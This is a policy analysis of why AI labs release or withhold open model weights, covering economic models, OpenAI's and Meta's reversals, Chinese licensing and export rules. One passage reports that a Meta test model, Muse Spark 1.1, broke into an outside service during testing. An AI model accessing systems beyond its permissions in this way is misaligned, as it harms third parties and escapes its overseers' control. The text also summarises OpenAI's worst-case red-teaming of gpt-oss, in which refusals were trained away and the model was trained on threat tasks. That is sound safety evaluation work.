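The pattern resembles the race model's prediction, but Habibi explains it financially. Releasing a model openly speeds up the technology's growth, while keeping it closed brings immediate income from licences and paid access. That income is larger when the free alternatives are worse, as in the $100 model example. The pattern alone cannot show whether labs close their best models to protect sales or to keep rivals from learning.

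Habibi also predicts, from theory, that medium-sized firms are the most likely to open their models. Size means the share of all applications suited to language models that the firm owns. A plausible reason is that a firm with few applications captures little of the growth that openness brings, while a firm with nearly all of them has few outsiders to help it.

Jamison and Yu asked whether openness pays for itself in the short run. Their data covered 95 models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen team, and ran from July 2023 to October 2025. For each month, they counted how many developers on Hugging Face had built on each model. They also scored each model's openness from 0 to 1 by averaging its marks for weights, licence, data, architecture, and how freely others could fine-tune and run it.

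They then fitted a structural model, which starts from assumptions about how firms decide and finds the numbers that best match what the firms did. In this one, an owner chooses how open to make its model, and developers choose which model to build on. The owner learns from what the developers do and uses it in the next generation:

next model's quality = 0.51 × current quality + 0.0005 × number of developers + terms for model size and owner

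By this estimate, a hundred more developers are associated with a 0.05 increase in the next model's quality, on a scale where the best model in the sample scored 0.575.

Jamison and Yu estimate what openness is worth by assuming that each owner opens its model until a little more openness would cost as much as it brings in. The costs include imitation by rivals and the income the owner could have earned from a more closed model. They set the cost figures so that their economic model reproduces the owners' actual choices, then divide the benefits into immediate returns and the value of better models later. The immediate returns cover less than half of the immediate costs, so the value of better models later has to cover the rest. Of the four owners with separate estimates, only Qwen has an immediate return statistically distinguishable from zero. That would make sense for a company with a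 cloud business, although the estimate does not isolate cloud revenue.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that owners choose what pays. If Mistral opened a model out of conviction, or a Chinese lab opened one to please its government, the calculation would tend to count the decision as an investment in future models. Five owners is also a very small sample for general conclusions about companies' motives.

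A more basic problem is that every model in the sample already has public weights and gets full marks for them, so all the variation in openness comes from licences, data, documentation and the like. Jamison and Yu therefore estimate what a lab gains by making an open-weight model more open, which may differ a lot from what it gains by publishing the weights in the first place. They also cannot observe a lab deciding to withhold its weights.

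Jamison and Yu's data do suggest another reason for labs to lose interest in openness as their models improve. Openness attracted more developers to weak models than to strong ones. In the fitted equation, its effect on adoption is 6.45 − 14.92 × quality, on a logarithmic scale. The effect is 3.9 at median quality, zero at a quality of 0.43, and negative for the strongest models in the sample. Jamison and Yu suggest that developers benefit less from openness in strong models because few have the computing power to run their own copies.

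They also estimated a separate penalty for being close to the frontier and found it was roughly zero. They say the penalty may still exist, because better models are also closer to the frontier and the estimated adoption effect probably includes most of it. Openness did decline overall as models approached the frontier.

### What the payoffs leave out

Mladenovic and colleagues assume that every lab knows all the gains, including those of its rivals. A real lab has to guess, and it cannot take the weights back if it guesses wrong. Suppose the challenger would gain 1 by opening but thinks the leader is equally likely to gain 0.4 or 1.2. Opening now improves the challenger's relative position by 0.6 or worsens it by 0.2, an average improvement of 0.2. If it could learn the leader's gain first, it would open only in the favourable case, and the average improvement would be 0.3. Waiting is therefore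 better if the delay loses it less than 0.1. Mladenovic and colleagues list uncertainty about the gains as an extension for future work. Adding it would probably make the labs in their model more cautious.

The winner-takes-all payoff is also extreme, because a lab with this payoff would prefer that everyone, itself included, made less progress if that put it slightly closer to the leader. Some labs may think this way, particularly if they expect the first very powerful system to dominate the rest. But Alibaba can make money whenever more people rent its servers, whoever has the best model.

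Even in a race, a lab's incentives depend on what the other labs keep private. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) considers an ideal case in which all labs publish their findings immediately and so advance from a shared frontier. With N labs, each then has a 1/N chance of winning regardless of how much it contributes, so extra effort no longer gives it a lead. But if labs can keep some research private, they again have a reason to race.

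Some companies also give reasons that don't fit easily into these business calculations. Newcomer's *soaring costs prompt fresh interest* reports that Poolside, a $12 billion American developer, recently refocused entirely on open source, a change its co-founder Eiso Kant called ideological. It also reports that other companies had moved away from openness because they worried about security as well as the business model.

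Security affects these payoffs only if misuse of the model harms the lab itself. If a criminal uses a published model to break into a hospital, the lab keeps its position in the race and its cloud revenue unless a court, a regulator or its customers penalize it. The challenger at position 6 would open its model whether or not such a break-in happened, because it counts only losses that change its distance from the leader.

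## Companies that reversed their release policy

OpenAI stopped publishing the weights of its main language models in 2020 and started again in 2025, with a model weaker than its best. Meta built its AI strategy on open weights for three years, kept its best model closed in April 2026, and released the weights of a later version that October. Several Chinese labs have kept publishing weights, but some have tightened their licences or held back their largest models. The companies mostly cited safety or principle for these changes, while reporters and critics have tended to suspect financial motives or competitive weakness.

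### OpenAI, from GPT-2 to gpt-oss

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a version with 124 million. The company said it feared malicious uses such as mass-produced fake news. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November.

OpenAI used those nine months to look for misuse and let outside researchers study the larger versions. By November it reported no strong evidence of misuse. But in August, two Brown University researchers had published their own model of the same size as the largest version, which they said took about $50,000 of computing. Withholding OpenAI's model was no longer delaying much, so it's hard to tell whether OpenAI's findings or the substitute mattered more in its decision to release. Some researchers thought the original warning was mostly publicity. Sales are a weaker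 explanation, because OpenAI wasn't yet selling access to any model.

OpenAI reversed its release policy in June 2020 with GPT-3, which it offered only through hosted access. It gave three reasons: the revenue would fund its research, the model was too large for most people to run, and misuse was easier to stop on its own servers. Any one of these could have been enough, so even if the explanation was honest, it doesn't show what OpenAI would have done without the revenue.

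OpenAI resumed releasing open weights on 5 August 2025 with gpt-oss, which came in sizes of about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. It was the company's first open language model in half a decade, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025).

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI's researchers tried to make it as dangerous as they could, and *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes the results. They first trained the model to stop refusing requests. For biology, they then gave it a web browser and trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats. For hacking, they trained it on "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text.

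The altered models still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. In biology, gpt-oss was at most slightly more capable than the open models already available.

A sensible test before an irreversible release is to estimate what a skilled attacker could do with the model's weights and compare that with what the attacker could do without them. But this test gets easier to pass as other labs publish stronger models. If every lab used it, each could truthfully report that its own release added little, while the best open models kept getting more capable.

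The tests help explain why OpenAI was willing to publish gpt-oss, but it probably wanted an open model partly because of competition. In January 2025, DeepSeek published R1, an open model that rivalled OpenAI's reasoning models. Within two weeks, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness. AI Frontiers credits R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 with reviving American interest in open models.

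However, OpenAI kept its best model closed. It launched GPT-5 two days after releasing gpt-oss, and AI Frontiers reports that OpenAI approved the release partly because gpt-oss was less capable than the best closed models.

### Meta closes its best model

Meta released the first Llama model to researchers in February 2023, and the weights soon leaked. From Llama 2 onwards, Meta let almost anyone download its models' weights. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote in 2024 that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". Meta earns its money from advertising, so a free model did not compete with anything it sold.

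Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025, was a disappointment. Critics alleged that Meta had trained it on benchmark answers, which Meta denied. The company also delayed the largest version, Behemoth. Zuckerberg later conceded that Llama 4 was "off the trajectory" Meta needed, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*.

In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of the data company Scale AI for $14.3 billion and made Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer. Meta also began hiring researchers on pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The next month, Zuckerberg cited risks from superintelligence and said Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*).

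In December, Bloomberg Law's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) cited people familiar with Meta's plans who said that a model codenamed Avocado, due in the spring, might be closed so that Meta could sell access to it.

On 8 April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark*. Meta kept the weights private, but Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg promised the same day that the Muse family would include new open models. Muse Spark scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, placing fourth behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 53 and two models from Google and OpenAI tied at 57.

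Wang later gave safety as the reason for keeping it closed. According to telecomlive's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*, he told Bloomberg that early training had set off warnings in some high-risk areas, "particularly around bio risk". He added that other labs were running into the same problem.

### Does the safety report support Wang's explanation?

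Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, partly supports him. Meta rated the model "high risk" in chemistry and biology before safeguards were applied, because it could not rule out that the model would substantially help someone carry out an attack. It rated the risks from hacking and loss of control "moderate or lower".

Meta then added safeguards that brought the chemical and biological rating down to the same level. Some of them, such as systems that detect persistent misuse and track users' behaviour over time, run on Meta's servers, so the low rating would not apply to open weights.

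The report doesn't establish that open weights would have been too dangerous, though. Meta assessed only the release it was planning. It assumed that users would not have the weights, so it did not test malicious fine-tuning, which OpenAI had tried on gpt-oss.

Meta also ran three tests of high-risk work on Muse Spark and three unnamed open models. The tests covered chemical threats, biological threats and carrying out an attack. The table gives the scores of Muse Spark and the strongest open model.

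| Test | Muse Spark | Best open model |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 |
| Carrying out an attack | 92.0 | 92.0 |

An open model therefore already scored slightly higher than Muse Spark on biological threats, the area Wang singled out. Judging by these scores, publishing Muse Spark would have added some capability in chemistry and little elsewhere. The scores could understate Muse Spark's abilities, since its safety training was still in place and may have made it refuse some tasks. Even so, they make it less clear that Meta's decision not to publish the model kept a dangerous biological capability from the public.

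The order of events doesn't settle the matter either. Bloomberg reported the plan to sell access months before Wang gave his explanation, but the early training he described may have come before that report. Meta could have seen worrying results and a business opportunity at about the same time.

Meta may also have withheld Muse Spark's weights for competitive reasons. It said the model matched one of the Llama 4 models with less than a tenth of the training computation. *Life After Llama* notes that Meta did not disclose the model's size, architecture or training methods. If Meta had found a way to train models with much less computation, rivals had more to learn from Muse Spark than from Llama 4. Releasing the weights would have revealed the architecture, though not everything about how the model was trained.

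### Meta partly reopens

Four months later, Meta published Muse Glimmer. The model has 30 billion parameters and an Apache 2.0 licence, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), and can run on a good laptop.

Meta made Glimmer by distillation, in which a small model is trained to imitate a larger one, in this case the closed Muse Spark. According to Verdict, the first phase of training used logit distillation, in which the small model is trained on the probabilities that the large one gives to possible next words. These probabilities carry more information than the single word the large model picks. Meta could therefore pass on some of Muse Spark's ability without publishing Muse Spark. Verdict also reports that Meta assessed Glimmer specifically for open-weight release.

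On the same day, 10 August, Meta said it would also open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which was then its most advanced model on the market, according to *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’* (Nolan, 2026). Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta would release the weights "in coming weeks".

They took 66 days, and Meta released better models in the meantime. It launched Muse Spark 1.3 without having decided whether to publish the weights, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. On 12 October, it released Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full through its API and coding product. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes them as the company's most capable models.

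Meta released the promised weights on 15 October under the name Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that this model is Muse Spark 1.2. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), it has 816 billion parameters and fits on two Mac Studio desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. That is far less hardware than the 64 accelerators Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3.

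Meta promised to open its best model but opened one it had already replaced. It may have waited for the replacement on purpose, or the safety work may have taken that long.

Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training and said the model met its thresholds for release. Meta didn't say in the announcement whether testers tried to remove that training, which anyone with the weights can attempt. It put detailed results in the model's documentation and promised a full evaluation report "soon", which would come after people already had the weights. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) had said in April that the same framework covers open, hosted and closed releases, so the framework didn't rule out an open release in principle. Meta may have concluded that 1.2 was safer than the original, or that the extra training was enough.

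The reopening also went ahead despite a hacking incident. An earlier version, Muse Spark 1.1, broke into an outside service during a test, according to The Next Web, which largely blames a testing supplier for leaving its systems online with the safeguards off.

Zuckerberg gives political reasons for the return to open weights. In an essay published with Glimmer, he argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and called for lower barriers to American open models so they could compete with Chinese ones, as Reuters also reported. But he has also said that not everything Meta does is open source, according to The Next Web. In the same interview, he criticised labs that train advanced models without releasing them. By that standard, Muse Wonder counts as released, since customers can use it even though they can't download it.

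Nolan suggests Meta may have been trying to reassure investors and regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) takes a similar view and describes Meta's strategy as struggling. This explanation would fit the theory that weaker labs have more reason to release their weights.

European law gives a company little reason to release the weights of a near-frontier model. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, but The Next Web points out that the exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk or models whose licences set user thresholds.

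### Chinese labs attach conditions

Alibaba releases the weights of some models and withholds others. In September 2025 it withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model at the time, while smaller Qwen3 models remained free to download. That arrangement suits a company that also sells cloud computing. But in July 2026 Alibaba promised to release the weights of the very large Qwen3.8. The open Qwen4 model that followed in December is small, so the company doesn't seem to have settled on whether to release its largest models.

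MiniMax kept releasing weights but tightened its licence. It had published earlier models on permissive terms, but in spring 2026 it released M2.7 under a licence that barred commercial use without its permission. The change would have made little difference to hobbyists. MiniMax partly reversed it with its next flagship, M3, which had a special condition only for larger businesses, but neither change would show up in a count of open-weight releases.

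In July 2026, the investment bank Goldman Sachs said that Chinese labs could start charging cloud companies to host their models, an idea it called "paid weights" (Dina, 2026, *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says*). The labs would earn something from the models' popularity while keeping them open to download.

In an article published on 28 July, Dina named Moonshot and Zhipu (Z.ai) as candidates and wrote that anyone could host their models for free. This was no longer true of Moonshot, which had released Kimi K3 a day earlier under a licence that requires larger hosts to negotiate.

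By December, Moonshot and MiniMax had licence terms that let them negotiate payment from big commercial users, though the terms don't show that any host has paid. DeepSeek still used the MIT licence, which has no such terms. Z.ai asks very large companies that use GLM-5.3 for a security review, not a fee.

Meta adopted a similar clause for Muse Spark Open, so Chinese companies are not the only ones with terms that charge for weights. Meta calls its commercial terms "limited" and says many developers can use the model for free. It listed seven companies that offered access to the model on the first day, including Together AI and Fireworks AI. If some of them grow large enough to need an agreement, Meta could earn money from the model without hosting it.

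None of these labs had stopped releasing weights altogether by December. Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro in November, although it removed hacking data first. DeepSeek's new policy of deciding on hosted access and downloads separately may matter more, because it lets the company sell its best model as a service while withholding the weights on safety grounds. The Chinese government may also influence such decisions.

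### Which explanation fits the cases?

| Change | Rank at the time | Source of revenue | Leadership | Safety finding | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-2, 2019 | Leading | No sales of access | New chief executive a month later | Feared misuse, found no strong evidence | Closed, then open |
| OpenAI, GPT-3, 2020 | Leading | Starting to sell access | No change | Misuse easier to stop on its own servers | Closed |
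| OpenAI, gpt-oss, August 2025 | Near the top | Subscriptions and hosted access | Same chief executive | Weaker than o3 even after malicious training | Weaker model open, best closed |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max, September 2025 | Behind the American leaders | Online retail and cloud | No change | None cited | Largest model closed, smaller ones open |
| Meta, Muse Spark, April 2026 | Fourth | Advertising, with reported plans to sell access | New chief AI officer in 2025 | "High risk" in chemistry and biology before safeguards | Closed |
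| MiniMax, M2.7, spring 2026 | Behind the American leaders | Apps and hosted access | No change | None cited | Weights public, licence tighter |
| Meta, Glimmer and Muse Spark Open, August to October 2026 | Behind OpenAI and Anthropic | Advertising and hosted access | No change | Muse Spark Open met Meta's thresholds | Smaller and older models open, best closed |

Revenue is the motive that best fits the closures. OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights as it began selling access to the model, and Meta withheld Muse Spark's while reportedly planning to sell access too. But Meta kept selling access after it resumed releasing weights, so selling access alone doesn't make a company withhold everything. It seems to give the company a reason to withhold whichever model it currently charges the most for.

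Safety is best supported as an explanation in the gpt-oss case, where OpenAI ran a demanding test before publishing the model. Muse Spark did receive a "high risk" finding, but Meta opened a later version six months after the original launch. If the danger was decisive in April, something must have reduced it by October. Additional training does not explain this very well, because users may be able to reverse it. But Chinese labs had published stronger models by then, so Meta could have reasoned that its own release would make less difference.

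A model's rank alone does not explain whether its developer releases the weights. Meta withheld the weights of Muse Spark when it was fourth on the Artificial Analysis index. Three months later, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, although it ranked higher, at third.

A change of leadership could have contributed to Meta's decision to withhold weights, since Wang had arrived ten months earlier. It can't explain Meta's later decision to release weights again, which was also made under Wang and Zuckerberg. Altman likewise ran OpenAI both when it withheld GPT-3's weights and when it released gpt-oss.

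Beyond this, it's unclear from these cases which causes mattered. Between April 2025 and April 2026, Meta had a failed launch, replaced its AI leadership, reportedly planned to sell access and received a worrying safety result, and then it reversed its release policy. All four could have contributed to that decision, or just one.

More statistical analysis wouldn't help much with so few cases. Coding rank, revenue, leadership and safety as yes or no gives 16 possible combinations, but the table has only seven rows. Five of those rows come from two companies, whose later decisions depended on their earlier ones. The table also leaves out labs that faced similar pressures and didn't change course, so it can't show how often those pressures lead to a reversal.

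Muse Spark 1.2 comes closest to a controlled comparison because Meta first offered it as a hosted model and then published its weights within a few months, under the same leaders. By then, Meta had better models to sell, had given 1.2 more safety training, and had made a public promise that would have been embarrassing to break. Even this release therefore has at least three possible explanations.

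### Most reversals are partial

In August 2025, AI Frontiers described an "unspoken consensus" among American companies to open models behind the frontier and close those at the cutting edge. It argued that this would leave everyone dependent on a few firms for the most capable AI. Meta's 2026 releases followed this pattern. It published Muse Spark Open three days after launching the stronger Muse Wonder, much as OpenAI had published gpt-oss two days before GPT-5.

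Sorting companies into open and closed is misleading. Meta was still publishing weights in October, but it had switched from releasing its flagship to releasing the model it had just replaced. That older model may be perfectly good for someone who wants to run a private model on two desktop computers.

Meta claimed only that Muse Spark Open was the best American open model, which suggests that it did not think the model was the best in the world. By early December, Amazon's Ergo was the best American open model in Raschka's comparison. Meta's return to open weights gave users another American supplier and a large model they could run at home, but it probably did not advance the open frontier.

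## How governments decide for the labs

Although no government runs Moonshot, DeepSeek, Meta or OpenAI, a single government decision can change what several labs publish. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models, and in October China began requiring labs to register certain technology before sending it abroad.

A lab is state-linked if a government can shape its release decisions through ownership, funding, approval, supplies or political pressure. Nearly every lab meets that definition, and some are linked to more than one state. Moonshot, for example, must follow China's export rules and rents computing power that the US government can cut off. Calling a lab state-linked therefore explains little without specifying how a government can influence it and whether that government can stop a release, cause one or only delay it.

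| Channel | Can it stop a release? | Can it cause one? | Can it delay one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Yes, with control of the board | Yes | Yes |
| Funding | Only of later models | Yes, if the money comes with that condition | Yes |
| Approval before release | Yes | No | Yes |
| Control of chips | Not of a finished model | Perhaps, by making hosting harder | Yes |
| Export law | Yes, until the weights are public | No | Yes |
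| Political signals | If the lab expects punishment | If the lab expects favour | Yes |

### Ownership and funding

A government that owns a lab can tell it to publish. The Institute of Foundation Models, which released K2-Horizon in September 2026, belongs to Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. The emirate's government founded and funds the university, so the institute would find it hard to publish against its wishes. A year earlier, the university and the Emirati company G42 released K2 Think, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model built on one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Even this state-funded project therefore depended on a Chinese company's decision to publish.

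Switzerland leaves more to its researchers. In September 2025, two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, along with the training data and code. Openness was the project's purpose from the start. The federal government funds these institutions but doesn't choose their models.

Neither country has come close to the frontier. K2-Horizon scores well below GLM-5.3, and the larger Apertus model was roughly comparable to models that Meta had published in 2024. If both countries stopped releasing models, the open frontier would not move. Their models are more useful as a backup, though not a fully independent one, because both countries train on American chips.

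Some Chinese labs receive public money directly. State-owned investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu bought into Zhipu, now Z.ai, in March 2025, and the company kept publishing its strongest models. DeepSeek's latest funding is private. Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*, reports that DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion in October with backing from the internet company Tencent. In the same week, Chinese state funds increased their support for Hua Hong, which makes older types of chip.

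An investor who dislikes a release can refuse to fund the lab's next model, but can't easily stop the lab from releasing one it has already trained. Small stakes can carry more power than their size suggests. In 2021, a Chinese state fund bought 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary and received one of its three board seats. But that subsidiary ran news and video apps, so the case is weak evidence about AI models.

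### Approval before release

China's main rules on public AI services took effect in August 2023 and apply to hosted services. Before a company offers the public a chatbot that could influence public opinion, it must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm. The rules don't prevent a lab from posting weights on a foreign website, because they exempt developers that don't serve the public in mainland China.

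Governments probably influence what is in the weights. Labs tend to use the same model at home and abroad, and Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese models are released with some political discipline built in. A lab that needs the regulator's goodwill for its main product may also hesitate to annoy it by releasing weights for download.

Under its December policy, DeepSeek approves its own releases. The company will compare each model it considers offering for download with the strongest open model and the leading closed models available at the time, according to ChinaTechNews. The policy also refers to red lines from a framework that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute. If other labs adopt the same red lines, several could withhold models at about the same time without anyone ordering them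 to.

No American law requires federal approval before a lab publishes a model. An executive order of June 2026 disclaimed any licensing requirement and called for a voluntary framework under which labs would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. But that same month, officials showed that they could do a lot with their existing powers.

### Washington makes Anthropic withdraw two models

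On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare calls the result a de facto licensing system, although the executive order disclaimed creating one.

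Anthropic could comply because it ran both models on its own servers. An order like this comes too late once a model's weights are public, so a government has to act before the release, when it knows less about what the model can do. That gives officials a reason to be stricter with open models than they were with Anthropic.

By contrast, *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, encouraged open-weight models as a matter of national influence and let developers decide whether to publish. A January 2025 export rule, which the Trump administration soon abandoned, controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published ones.

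The two positions have not yet come into conflict, because Meta's Muse Spark Open and Amazon's Ergo were both weaker than the best closed models. The positions would be tested if an American lab proposed to publish a model as capable as those Anthropic had to withdraw.

### China's registration rule

On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control catalogue. Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters, according to the Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). The public had until 15 November to comment.

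One part took effect immediately. Until the final catalogue comes into force, a company must register with the ministry before exporting anything on the draft list. The duty covers four situations:

- transferring ownership of a technology to someone abroad
- licensing a Chinese technology for use abroad
- a change of the technology's owner or controller to a foreign one
- any other case that the ministry names in a notice

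The company has to give details of itself, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected value of the deal. The form suits a sale to a known customer much better than a public download, which has no particular recipient and no price. Exports that a company had begun but not finished also count, so there is less room to rush a deal through. The rule on changes of control stops a lab from quietly escaping by selling itself to a foreign owner.

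Under the draft, China would ban exports of 14 of the 40 technologies and require a licence for the other 26. CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) published the ministry's explanation. The banned group includes AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code, while AI-assisted discovery of software flaws would need a licence. The ministry also explained how it would treat the different ways in which a foreigner might obtain a restricted model:

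| Route abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, website, app or online software | Outside the controls |
| Small version on a user's own device | Outside the controls |
| Technology already public | Outside the controls |
| New open-source release | Automatic licence |
| Copy on the developer's own cloud abroad | Can receive an automatic licence |
| Other local deployment abroad | Licence required |

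These rules are more lenient towards the release route that is hardest to control. A Chinese lab needs a licence to install a restricted model for one foreign bank, but it gets a licence automatically if it publishes the weights for anyone to use. A ministry concerned only about dangerous capabilities would be stricter about publishing the weights. The ministry says it wants to support an open-source ecosystem, and that the automatic procedure lets companies export more or less as soon as they file.

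### Could Beijing use the rule to stop a release?

So far the rule has caused little visible delay. Yicai's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) cites an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, which said that DeepSeek and MiniMax completed their registrations within six days. The account took this as proof that Beijing was setting limits rather than imposing a ban. It also assured companies that they could continue "their commercialization efforts as usual", as quoted in Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026).

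State media have an interest in reassuring foreign customers. MiniMax's notice to the Hong Kong stock exchange is better evidence, because a listed company can get into trouble for misleading investors. According to Yicai's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026), the notice confirmed the registration for open release and overseas licensing, including for some models that MiniMax had not yet released. The ministry can therefore learn of a release in advance, and a company can clear several models at once.

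Moonshot also published K3.1 Pro's weights about when it had promised, less than three weeks after the rule took effect.

The draft still leaves Beijing considerable discretion. An automatic licence helps with restricted technology but not with anything on the banned list, and it isn't obvious where a general-purpose model belongs. GLM-5.3, which can build working attacks, could be classed as a language model that happens to write malicious code or as a technology for generating it. The ministry's wording suggests that it has specialised tools in mind, but officials could read it more broadly. They couldn't do much about GLM-5.3 in any case, because EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that its weights are already out.

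The other banned AI items look less relevant to the labs that publish weights. AFP's *China Eyes Curbs On AI, Biotech, Solar Exports* (2026) lists models trained on China's "core data", and Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. The ban on models trained on core data would cover a model trained mostly on web pages only if officials defined core data very broadly.

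Columnist Catherine Thorbecke gives what seems the most sensible summary in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026). She writes that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply of open models, but isn't doing so. Before October, officials who wanted to stop a download would have had to improvise. Now they have a form, a list and a legal basis, and can change "automatic" to "case by case" without inventing a new system.

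### Chips and copied answers

Controlling chips works more slowly. A lab that has finished training a model can publish the weights even if it has few chips left, but it can't train the next model without chips.

American export controls keep the best chips out of China, so Chinese labs have rented them in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it completely loses access to rented chips abroad.

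A doubling to a year implies that Moonshot now leaves about six months between major releases. If releases are regular, the average age of its newest major model would rise from three months to six. Training with fewer chips might also reduce the quality of its models. The open frontier would fall back by less if another lab released a comparable model in the meantime. But other Chinese labs that rent chips abroad face the same rule, so the usual alternatives to Moonshot's models might be late too.

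Chip shortages may also encourage labs to publish their weights. Webster points out that a lab with few chips struggles to serve its users while it trains the next model. If it publishes the weights, other companies can serve the model. US chip policy could therefore make Chinese labs publish less often while giving them another reason to publish what they have.

The US government also wants to stop Chinese labs from learning from American models. The Next Web reported that on 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" by training on their answers. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason for the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among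 several. The accusation doesn't prevent Chinese companies from publishing their models, but if it leads American companies to block distillation successfully, later Chinese models could be delayed or weaker. The size of that effect depends on which of Reuters' sources is right.

### What Beijing has signalled

Labs also respond to informal signals from governments. In early July 2026, Reuters cited three people familiar with the talks in reporting that China's Ministry of Commerce had spent a month in meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to their best models, including unreleased ones (relayed in The News International, *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*, 2026).

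On 17 July, China's leader, Xi Jinping, told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "we must" encourage "open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Ten days later, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, the strongest Chinese model, so whatever officials had told the other companies had not prevented its release.

Webster disagrees with some observers who took the speech as a final decision in favour of open weights. Xi presented four views on AI, and openness was the first. The second called for risk awareness and for keeping AI secure and controllable, and the speech ended with an appeal for better measures against loss of control. Chinese policy has paired development with security for years, including in the 2023 rules on AI services. The phrase about open source goes back to a national AI plan of 2017, before large language models existed, when it referred to open-source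 development and sharing technology more generally. Webster concludes that the leadership wants both openness and control and hasn't settled how to balance them.

The October list fits that reading, since it combines new controls with an automatic licence for open source. The licence also makes the encouraging half of the speech harder to dismiss as a slogan, because ministries rarely exempt things they want to stop. Officials are also proud of the results. In September, a Ministry of Commerce official announced that Chinese AI models had passed 10 billion downloads worldwide, according to 羊城派's *商务部：中国的人工智能大模型全球累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026). He listed the models among China's contributions to the world, along with solar panels and wind turbines.

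Webster gives several reasons for this enthusiasm. Open models put Chinese technology into products around the world, may send customers to Chinese cloud companies, and help start-ups attract investors and staff. They also undercut expensive American models, which must appeal to a government that resents American chip controls.

He thinks a threat to Chinese computer systems is more likely to change Beijing's mind than dissidents using open models against the Communist Party, a trigger people often suggest. He considers the latter unlikely because dissidents who wanted to reach many Chinese people would still have to use platforms that check identities and monitor posts, and because the strongest models need hardware worth millions of dollars to run at full capacity. Mark Witzke, a technology policy researcher quoted by Shen (2026) in the South China Morning Post, also expects that China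 may decide, as the US did, that models with Mythos-like abilities are too dangerous to release, "especially in open form".

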